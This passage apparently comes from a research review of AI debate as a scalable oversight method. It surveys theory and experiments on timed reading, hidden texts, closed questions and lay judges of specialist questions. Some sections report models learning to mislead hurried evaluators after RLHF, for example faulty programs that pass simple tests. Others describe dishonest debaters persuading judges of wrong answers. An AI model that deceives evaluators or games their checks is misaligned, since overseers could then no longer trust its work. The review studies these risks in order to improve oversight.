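One reply comes from the mathematical theory of debate, which defines the gap as a shortage of computation. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computation. If both sides play perfectly, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

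One example is counting the prime numbers below a very large number, such as 2 to the power of 100. The first debater states a total and how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the two smaller counts must also be false. The second debater points to a false count, and the first must then divide that half in the same way. After about 100 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Checking every number directly, at a billion per second, would take about 40 trillion years.

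This judge lacks only time, but no practical amount of time would be enough, so a gap can be enormous even when more time would close it in principle. The 90-second experiment reproduces the kind of gap the theory describes on a much smaller scale, since a full reading would have taken only 10 to 20 times as long as the judges had.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extends the theory to human judgement. Its example is a model that drafts a long legal contract, where a single misplaced comma could be costly but having experts read every draft would be too expensive. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a debate can settle whether such work is correct with a fixed number of human judgements, however long the work is. The honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with no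 such limit. The gap is one of time because the debaters must be able to set out their reasoning in a form that careful human analysis, however lengthy, could have checked.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads the step's number, its claimed result and its two inputs. In a computation with a million simple steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to identify the step and three more to check it. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debates between real language models would require so little reading.

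The timed reading experiments did not test this mechanism, because they never narrowed the dispute to one small claim that a judge could check in the time available. Judges received two complete cases, and the follow-up added rebuttals to read. An experiment closer to the theory would let the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single line of the story and let the judge spend the 90 seconds on that line.

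Limited computation resembles limited reading time when a long task divides into small steps, the judge can get each step right, and the final answer depends on the steps in a known way. Checking that no clause in a contract contradicts a given list of rules might qualify. Deciding whether the contract is fair may not, since fairness depends on weighing the clauses together. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarise such evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary, but they are unsure this would work when the evidence does not combine simply.

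The comparison also fails when judges make mistakes that more time would not correct. Zhang and colleagues note that formal analyses of debate assign the checking to an efficient algorithm that only occasionally consults a person. In their own model, the person does the checking and may make mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for human judgements that vary at random, but their theory treats human judgement as the standard of correctness, so an error that everyone makes would count as the right answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how people interpret it, even if the protocol reaches the correct verdict. Such framing could still mislead a judge with unlimited time.

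### When supervisors really are short of time

Unlike other artificial gaps, a time limit reproduces the pressure on reviewers when AI agents act faster than people can check their work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this situation "oversight saturation". Tired reviewers may then approve requests by reflex or stop forming their own view of the task.

Time pressure can also change how people treat advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, average reliance on an AI system's advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, while confidence barely changed. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure slightly reduced accuracy and made people worse at telling when to follow the AI. A protocol for busy supervisors has to work for people under this pressure,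 and an unhurried judge who can't see the text does not represent them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compares how well hurried evaluators judge a model's output before and after RLHF. Some evaluators had three minutes to assess an answer to a QuALITY question, with the passage in front of them. Others had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests. The last two columns of the table cover only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

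| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model specific to the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with a general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. The evaluators were no lazier after training, since they still used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that evaluators had sensibly written to save time.

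However, these figures do not show what happens when models are trained on hurried people's verdicts. Wen and colleagues trained the models on automatic substitutes for human ratings, and the substitute specific to the story task came from evaluators who had no time limit. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports more serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers, was not given the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to give answers that sounded correct.

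When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, so the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment. In the programming experiment, the software had also cut about a third of the problem descriptions. The story results are now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, while the programming results are less clearly compromised.

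According to the critics, the original team defended the reward model's lack of access to the story as realistic, because human evaluators can't check everything either. That defence treats a lack of time as a lack of information. An evaluator with three minutes can search the story for a suspicious quote, and the chance of being caught gives a model some incentive not to invent one. A reward model with neither the story nor verified quotes can only judge whether an argument sounds plausible.

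Another approach is to train models to produce work that people can check quickly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right made its solutions hard for people to assess under time pressure. They then trained it to convince a small "verifier" model of both correct and deliberately wrong solutions, while the verifier learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at spotting the dishonest ones. The model also became less accurate than one trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports accuracies of 60% and 80% respectively, and proposes having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that it is easier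 to check.

School mathematics suits this approach because an adult checking it probably lacks little except time. Reviewing the work of AI agents can be harder. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. More time on the same checks would probably not have revealed those defects.

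## The same debates with and without a hidden text

Debate helped judges who could not see a story but did not help judges who could skim it for a few minutes. Those experiments also used different judges, debaters and rules, so the kind of gap may not fully explain the contrast. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct test, using the same models and protocols throughout and varying the task so that the judge lacked access to a text in some debates and lacked only ability in others.

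### Nine tasks and four judges

The researchers sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks and offered two answers to each question, one of them correct. The tasks fall into three groups:

- **Hidden article (three tasks).** Only the debaters can read the article. The articles are QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles for a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, and experts' explanations for GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics.
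- **Closed questions (five tasks).** The judge and the debaters see the same question and have no article. One task is GPQA again, without the explanations. The others are MMLU, which covers school and college subjects; TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models to repeat common falsehoods; PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems; and a set of school mathematics problems in which the judge chooses between two short programs.
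- **Images (one task).** The judge and the debaters see the same college-level questions, which combine text and pictures.

Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. For each turn, the model drafted four arguments and picked the most persuasive. When an article was hidden from the judge, the debaters could use verified quotes from it. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open Google model), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The study dates from mid-2024, and all four models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

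The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its unaided accuracy.

| Judge | Hidden article | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Debate better | Debate worse |

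Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate and unaided judging were equally accurate. To estimate it, the researchers randomly swapped the two results on individual questions, repeated this 10,000 times, and counted how often this produced such a difference. The result for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence of a benefit, because even if debate had no effect on any of the four judges, p would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 for at least one of them nearly one time in five.

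The last row of the table shows the clearest difference between the gaps. When the article is hidden, Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge lacks only the article, and debate helps. On closed questions it has the same information and ability as the debaters, and listening to them makes it less accurate than when it answers alone. Khan and colleagues had found something similar in a smaller test. A dishonest debater can talk a better-informed judge out of a correct answer, but can't lower a judge's accuracy much if it starts near chance.

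Even in the tasks with a hidden article, every judge, including Gemma 7B, did better when it read the article than when it judged a debate about it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model uses information better when it gets it directly than through a debate.

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process pictures, so on the image task it was again both judge and debater. The task therefore provides no evidence about weaker judges. The difference between debate and unaided judging was not significant (p = 0.11).

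### When the adviser chooses the side

Debate beat assigned consultancy on both the hidden-article tasks and the closed questions. Its lead was less secure when the consultant could choose which answer to argue for. Kenton and colleagues simulated this open version by selecting the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked the question directly. They selected a favoured side in each debate the same way. They revised these results in July 2024, and the main change was higher scores for open consultancy.

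On hidden-article tasks, open consultancy led to more accurate verdicts than open debate. On closed questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either, while weaker judges did better with consultancy. But judges in open consultancy were about as likely to believe the consultant when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Judges in open debate were much better at rejecting the model's mistakes, although they also rejected more of its correct answers.

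Overall accuracy can conceal this difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of the closed questions. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of a consultant's choices, right or wrong. The judge's accuracy is then:

(0.84 × 0.95) + (0.16 × 0.05) = 81%

Now suppose that a debate leads the judge to accept 85% of the model's correct choices and reject 45% of its wrong ones:

(0.84 × 0.85) + (0.16 × 0.45) = 79%

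Debate scores slightly lower in this example, but the judge catches nine times as many of the model's errors. Kenton and colleagues consider catching such errors perhaps the most important requirement for training, because a judge that accepts them would reward the model for repeating them. Rejecting more correct answers is still a drawback, and whether catching more errors outweighs it depends on how often the model is wrong.

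### One set of science questions in two versions

The groups of tasks differ in subject as well as in the gap, so debate might suit stories better than mathematics. GPQA appears in both groups, so comparing its two versions is a way to check this. In the hidden-article version, the debaters can read and quote an expert's explanation of the correct answer, and the judge sees only what they quote or say about it. In the closed version, nobody has the explanation.

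The reported results differ between the two versions. Kenton and colleagues say that the earlier findings on QuALITY carried over to their other hidden-article tasks, including the version of GPQA with a hidden explanation. *Empirical Progress on Debate* lists closed GPQA among the tasks on which the DeepMind team got no positive results for debate. However, the significance tests apply to whole groups of tasks, and 128 questions is a small sample. For a judge that is right about 75% of the time, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way on one task, compared with 3.4 points on all 640 closed questions. Comparing the two versions therefore gives better evidence that the hidden explanation matters than of how much it matters.

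In both versions, an unaided judge has only the question and two answers. Debaters who have the hidden explanation know which answer is right and why, and they have passages that the judge can trust. The subject, the judge and the debating model stay the same. The comparison still does not isolate the kind of gap, because the explanation puts the debaters further ahead of the judge and also gives them an easy way to share what they know.

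The document is also unusually one-sided. A story may contain material for both debaters, but an explanation of the correct answer offers little to a debater who must argue against it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation makes GPQA much simpler. Success on this version therefore probably overstates how well debate would work when nobody has an answer key. Failure on the closed version could be due to the debaters' ignorance instead of the judge's weakness, since the debater with the correct answer may not know why it is correct.

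Two further conditions would help to separate these effects. In one, the debaters could read the explanation but not quote it verifiably, which would show how much their extra knowledge helps on its own. In the other, they could quote from a textbook chapter that covers the subject without answering the question, which would show how much trusted evidence helps when it doesn't contain the answer.

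### Why debater strength mattered more when the text was hidden

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether better debaters lead to more accurate verdicts. They used the four models as debaters, plus a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that chose the best of four drafts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings of one-round arguments, and the researchers rated each debater by how often it won.

On hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. On closed questions, both the ratings and the judges' accuracy varied less from one debater to another. The researchers suggest this is because judges depend more on the debaters when the article is hidden.

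A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a judge already knows the answers to a share k of the questions and ignores the debate on those. On the rest it relies on the debate and is right with probability q. Its accuracy is:

k + (1 − k) × q

If better debaters raise q from 70% to 80%, a judge that knows only 10% of the answers improves from 73% to 82%. A judge that knows 60% improves from 88% to 92%, which is less than half the gain. The judge's knowledge would also bring the debaters' ratings closer together, because skilled debaters have no advantage when the judge ignores the arguments.

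Rising accuracy with stronger debaters is one of the main reasons to hope that debate will keep working as AI improves. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker and less consistent trend than Khan and colleagues had, and suggest that the earlier finding may not generalise robustly beyond QuALITY. In their data, debaters always had an advantage when arguing for the correct answer, but on closed questions that advantage did not clearly grow with skill.

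The closed questions are not necessarily the better guide here. Like a judge who can't see the text, people judging superhuman AI on questions far beyond them would know few of the answers and depend heavily on the debaters. The resemblance ends when the debaters have no trusted passages to quote, because the judge's dependence then gives a skilled liar more influence too.

### Little room for improvement, or judges too weak to follow

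The disappointing results on closed questions might reflect the test more than debate itself, because there may have been little gap to close. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 84% of the closed questions correctly by itself, and 88% of the hidden-article questions when it had the article. If these figures are rough ceilings, a judge that scores 75% on closed questions can gain only nine points, while one that scores 55% without the article can gain 33. Closing half of each gap would add 4.5 points in the first case and 16.5 in the second. The first gain would be hard to distinguish from chance, even though debate had closed the same share of the gap.

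The judges' starting scores in this example are invented, but the problem it illustrates is real. The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are compatible with a modest benefit that the study was too small to measure well. But Gemma 7B was the weakest judge and should have had the most room to improve, so a lack of room does not explain why debate made it less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the debates, which would also explain why it gained nothing when the article was hidden. Stronger judges also had trouble. The researchers read 24 debates on closed questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, half from PrOntoQA and half from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's case. The TruthfulQA errors were more varied.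 Six involved ambiguous questions, and only one debate was impossible to settle without verified outside information.

In the logic debates, the judge was shown the right objection but did not use it. This kind of failure is less likely with hidden stories, where the evidence is ordinary prose.

Whether this makes the results too pessimistic depends on why the judges failed. Developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this leaves models poorly prepared to judge debates. Asking judges to reason step by step did not help and sometimes made them less accurate, perhaps because they then paid less attention to the stronger models' reasoning. Training judges for the task might fix these problems, and if so, the study understates what debate can do. Results from newer models offer some support for this view. *When does debate help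 a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported that debate helped in three of five pairings with no hidden text.

But if a judge fails because it can't follow the reasoning, that failure is part of what the experiment should measure. People may also be unable to follow a superhuman AI's arguments. Kenton and colleagues call this a key uncertainty, and their study used neither human judges nor superhuman debaters.

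Like the debaters that Khan and colleagues used, these debaters were models trained to be honest, which biases the results upward. Nobody had trained them to win debates, which could bias the results in either direction, since such training might improve honest rebuttals as well as deception.

### The case for testing several abilities

Kenton and colleagues argue that experiments should use gaps in several abilities, because hiding a text from the judge leaves much of the theory of debate untested, especially the value of rebuttal. Extra rounds did not help in Khan and colleagues' QuALITY debates, which suggests that opening statements were enough to settle the questions. Verified quotes also seemed to contribute more than the arguments did, and people supervising superhuman AI may have no equivalent. A protocol could therefore do well on QuALITY without helping a judge assess difficult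 reasoning.

The results support the case against relying on information gaps alone. For three of the four judges, debate compared less favourably with unaided judging when nothing was hidden. Someone who had seen only the hidden-article results would have been too optimistic about debate between these models.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, so the more varied tasks did not show that rebuttal helps either. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mildly negative sign, though they think training might teach debaters to use later rounds better. A stronger test would use questions on which a false opening argument sounds convincing until the opponent replies.

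A general capability gap also makes failures harder to diagnose. Hiding an article removes one known thing from the judge, but replacing Gemini 1.5 Pro with GPT-3.5 changes the judge's knowledge, reasoning and attention together, so experimenters cannot tell from a wrong verdict which of them was missing. Still, this kind of gap is closer to the one people may face with superhuman AI. Kenton and colleagues propose giving judges and debaters different access to tools, code execution or images, which would let experimenters vary one advantage at a time.

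## Limiting expertise: lay people judging specialist questions

More time would help a hurried reader, but it may do little for a judge who lacks expertise. Bowman and colleagues tried the same simple protocol, a chat with an unreliable AI assistant, on both specialist exam questions and timed reading, which allows a direct comparison.

### One assistant and two gaps

The exam questions came from MMLU, and many of them need specialist knowledge. The reading questions came from QuALITY, with a limit of five minutes each. Five people worked on each task, but the researchers dropped the top scorer from each group. Without help, one had scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the reading questions. Both scores were higher than the assistant's, so neither person was less capable than the assistant at the task. The remaining four in each group answered 100 four-option questions with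 the assistant and another 100 without it.

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Ceiling (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |
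| Share of the gap closed by one person with assistant | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The participants' notes show a larger difference between the two tasks than the last row does. The gaps in that row look similar, but the exam ceiling is only the test creators' guess at how a committee of experts would score. On the reading task, participants asked the assistant for a quote and looked for it in the story. When it paraphrased, they searched for an unusual term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun". On the exam questions, they had no outside source. They could only compare the assistant's answers with each other, for example by resetting the conversation and asking about each option separately, which would not expose an assistant that was consistently wrong.

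With the assistant, the average mismatch between people's confidence and their actual accuracy fell from 17 points to 7 on the reading task but doubled from 6 to 12 on the exam questions. Combining four people's answers added nine points to the reading score but fewer than three to the exam score. The exam group may have gained less because its members had all accepted the same false claims, but four people are too few to establish this.

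In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more messages with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly, and a second dataset showed the same pattern. On the reading questions, conversation length made no difference. The researchers suspect that people answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the assistant. The pattern is weak evidence by itself, because people also talk longer about questions they find hard.

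A rough calculation supports their suspicion. Suppose a person knows 43% of the exam answers and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives the observed unaided accuracy of 57%. If that person copies the assistant instead of guessing, accuracy becomes:

0.43 + (0.57 × 0.572) = 75.6%

The measured figure for the exam was 75.4%. The same calculation for the reading task gives 72%, nearly five points below what people achieved. People could therefore have got the exam result without evaluating the assistant's reasoning, but the reading result is harder to explain that way. The calculation favours the copying explanation, since it assumes that people always recognise what they know and that the assistant does equally well on the questions they don't know. Some exam participants probably did catch errors, but whatever part of the gain came from people knowing things the model did not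 will shrink as models learn more.

Recchia and colleagues then tested lay people on questions they knew little about. They gave 192 people two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Alone, people were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After chatting with an AI assistant, they were right 71% of the time, still less than the 75% for the assistant's own direct answers. Half the participants had also read arguments for both answers. Their overall advantage was not statistically significant, but they were more accurate on the questions the assistant got wrong.

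### What remains after half an hour on the web

Bowman and colleagues barred their participants from looking anything up. Researchers have to lift that ban to find out how much of an expertise gap is only missing information, and GPQA did so when checking its science questions. Experts with PhDs answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts reached 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The non-experts spent over 30 minutes per question on average, according to Klu's *GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A)*.

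The 65% figure understates what the experts knew. According to a research group at NYU, in a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question's writer, the expert later described having made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. Both figures cover every question collected, including the poor ones the creators later removed.

Guessing among four options would give 25%. If the non-experts would have scored no better than that without the web, their half-hour of research closed less than a fifth of the gap:

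(34 − 25) ÷ (74 − 25) = 0.18

If the lay people would have beaten chance without the extra information and time, those aids closed even less of the gap. These were able people, many of them doctoral students in other subjects, and they had far more time than the few minutes given to judges in the timed reading experiments. Most of the gap remained after the researchers removed the usual limits on information and time.

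Other specialist questions are easier to research. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, ten lay people answered two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, with about 20 minutes of web research per question and no AI help. They averaged 73% correct. Two scored close to 90% and two scored below 60%, so the size of the gap varied widely between lay people on the same questions.

Another 106 people saw an AI system's answer before doing the same research. They scored about 74%, no better than the AI system's 75%. Their research made them more confident in its answer even when it was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. They could check the AI system on the web, but they seem to have treated any support for one of its claims as support for its conclusion.

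### Debates about unfamiliar technology

A debate might protect judges from this mistake by giving them a case against each answer. Carro and colleagues tested this in 2026 with people who knew little about the subjects being debated. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror molecules, nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and quantum computers. In one pair, the true statement was that the supercomputer Frontier became the first public "exascale" machine in 2022, and the false one was that it became the first "petascale" machine.

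Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, debated each pair of specific statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The debaters had no privileged text or verified quotes. Judges first chose between two broad statements about the topic, for example about whether anyone had built a working quantum computer. The researchers balanced the sample so that roughly half the judges began with a mistaken general belief. Judges then picked one of the two specific statements, read the debate and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

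The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the basic debate condition, the share of the 92 judges who were correct rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Chance alone would produce a change this large 2.8% of the time, after correcting for the number of comparisons. In consultancy, the share of the 80 judges who were correct went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

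The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group, so some of its gain could be a recovery from an unlucky start. That is probably not the whole explanation, because 19 of the 54 debate judges who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. If the judges had been guessing again, they would have abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones. Judges in consultancy did abandon right and wrong answers at almost equal rates.

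Judges in two other conditions also read debates and answered again before discussing them with anyone. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Ten points is therefore probably a better estimate of the benefit than the headline figure of 16. This benefit is modest, since debate closed about a fifth of the gap between the judges' initial accuracy and 100%, compared with around four fifths when human debaters could quote from a hidden story. The margin of error on the comparison with consultancy also includes no difference, mainly because so few people took part in consultancy.

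Further conditions tested whether the benefit could be extended. After a debate on one question, another group of 89 judges answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Discussion between judges did not improve accuracy, with people in the discussion groups scoring 63% after reading debates and 62% after talking. Combining independent verdicts worked better. When the researchers simulated groups of three and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

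### Model judges that already knew the answers

Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, with mixed results. The table covers six of these models answering without instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% (significant gain) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
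| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant loss) |

All of these models started well ahead of the human judges, probably because the facts were in their training data. They were less able than Claude Opus 4.5, but most of them had little left to learn on these questions. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the most room to improve, but its accuracy fell to chance. Another small Gemma model had also done worse after debates in which nothing was hidden.

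To recreate the mistaken beliefs that people held, the researchers instructed the models to hold true or false views about each topic. Debate then significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the other leading models. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with false views fell from 13% to 8%. The researchers had told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason, and they acknowledge that some results may reflect how a model balanced those two instructions. A model that has the right fact but is told to believe otherwise also differs from a person who never learned it.

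Panels of models did not solve the problem. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, and requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In these panels, judges who held the minority view after the debate often adopted the majority view, whether or not it was right. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed models and personas.

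### Judges with strong prior beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many hold firm opinions. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. One claim, for example, was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim using reference sources, and the judges could question the debaters.

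| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate made both groups about seven points more accurate. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger for people with mainstream views, mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued for a false answer to a mainstream judge who had started out right, the judge kept the right answer only 40% of the time. Among sceptics, debate's advantage was small enough that it could be due to chance.

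This result is encouraging evidence that debate can overcome existing opinions, a question the experiments with hidden stories had left open. The evidence is less encouraging for the most confident judges. Among those who began wrong and at least 70% sure, a third changed to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42% after a consultancy, though that difference could also be due to chance. General scientific beliefs also helped little in judging specific claims, since people with mainstream views were barely more accurate than the sceptics at the start.

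Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. After debates, these judges reached 78.5%, while people and GPT-4o without a persona each reached about 70%. Carro and colleagues found no comparable advantage for models with assigned beliefs, and suggest that one study's instructions may have overridden the models' existing knowledge more than the other's did.

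### Why an expertise gap resembles the real one

A lay person judging a question in organic chemistry may not know which concept the answer depends on, or notice that a debater has left it out, whereas a judge who cannot read a story still knows what to ask for. The GPQA result shows how much this matters, because people who do not know what to search for get little help from a search engine.

Lay people cannot easily make up for missing expertise by asking an AI system what to look up. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 write research questions to help people check its answers. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to help a non-expert, and people who received them did no better than people who didn't. Lay people had no reliable way to tell which questions were useful.

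Judges also need to be able to interpret the evidence. In a debate over a patient's treatment, one debater might quote a genuine guideline that recommends a certain drug, and the other might quote an exception for patients with poor kidney function. Whether the exception applies depends on the patient's blood results, which a judge without medical training can't interpret. In the debate about the arms dealer Pashkov, a longer quotation was enough to expose a misleading one because anyone could understand it. In the medical debate, the judge would have to interpret any further quotations too. Supervisors of a superhuman system could have the same difficulty even if they had access to every document.

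In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) doubt, for similar reasons, that success in experiments that artificially restrict information will carry over to harder problems. They also note that most experiments record only whether a judge chose the right answer. A judge might reject a false argument because of its tone or a harmless slip, which would not work against a better liar. To expose such cases, they collected flawed solutions in which experts had marked the errors. For 191 GPQA questions, specialists revised false solutions so that the mistakes might fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the web. Experimenters can use the marked errors to check whether a debate leads the judge to the real mistake.

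### Where the resemblance fails

Human experts had to be taught, so their fields have textbooks, worked examples and popular explanations, and language models have learned from many of these. A debater explaining a surgical complication can reuse an explanation that teachers have refined over decades, but nobody will have written an introduction to a concept that a superhuman system has just invented. The system might explain it very well, but experiments with lay judges can't show that, and they probably overstate how well protocols would explain new ideas.

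GPQA weakens this objection but does not remove it. The non-experts could find many explanations online and still failed, so the existence of explanations does not close the gap. But a debater can find the right explanation for a judge and apply it to the question. It is unknown how well a debater could do this without any human explanation to start from.

An answer key also favours questions whose answers somebody can defend, which leaves out expertise that specialists cannot put into words. *FindTheFlaws* gives the example of an AI system that predicts the next word from thousands of subtle patterns. If it cannot explain its best prediction, training it to win debates may encourage it to choose a word that is easier to argue for. The same could happen wherever a system's judgement is better than its explanations.

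Another objection is that specialist questions may depend on recall. From the New World's *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark*, a critical commentary, treats GPQA mainly as a test of finding information. If a single forgotten fact settles a question, the judge's gap is one of information after all, though there is no document to quote from. The half-hour searches suggest that GPQA takes more than a quick lookup, but they can't show whether the questions are difficult because the facts are hard to find or because the ideas are hard to understand.

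This objection is more serious for Carro and colleagues' debates. In one of them, the judge had to decide whether the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater with the true statement cited Concorde, a supersonic airliner that entered commercial service in 1976. The opponent replied that you can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge could have settled the question with an encyclopedia and no training in aeronautics. The researchers agree that their questions are structurally simple and do not require long chains of reasoning. They also wrote the statements themselves, from sources such as NASA, and no specialists verified them, so some of the official answers could be wrong or ambiguous.

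The judges in these debates lacked a fact, as in the hidden-story experiments, but had no verified quotes to help them decide whom to believe. That makes the improvement from debate more impressive in one respect, but it is still weak evidence about judges who would not understand the answer even after looking it up.

Finally, these tests stop at the level of human experts, whose answers become less reliable as questions get harder. For *FindTheFlaws*, practising clinicians and doctors in training answered 319 difficult medical exam questions, with web access and a median of 29 minutes per question. They agreed with the official answers only 51 to 59% of the time. On 97 questions, neither of the two doctors assigned chose the official answer. The researchers had selected questions that GPT-4 usually got wrong according to the official answers, which would also have selected for mistakes in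 those answers. Some disagreements may also reflect differences between British and American practice. Even so, an experimenter could not be confident about how often a judge was right on those 97 questions.

AI systems now outperform experts on some of the standard tests. In September 2026 the best model scored 95% on the most carefully checked part of GPQA, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* describes the old way of building such tests as obsolete, including its reliance on questions that experts answer better than models. Strict sandwiching requires experts who outperform the model, so it no longer works with these questions. Experimenters could still use them by asking experts to judge debates between systems that outperform them in their own field, and scoring the verdicts against answers that specialists have already confirmed.

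### Experts are lay people in most fields

The sandwiching design treats experts as one group, but their knowledge is uneven. The NYU group notes that even specialists in the same branch of a science may know different things, which helps explain why they made mistakes on GPQA. The non-experts who scored 34% had comparable training, but in other subjects. Their difficulty therefore fairly represents what a scientist would face when supervising an AI system that works across biology, chemistry and physics at once. No individual could serve as the expert for tasks like that, even if each part had someone who could handle it.

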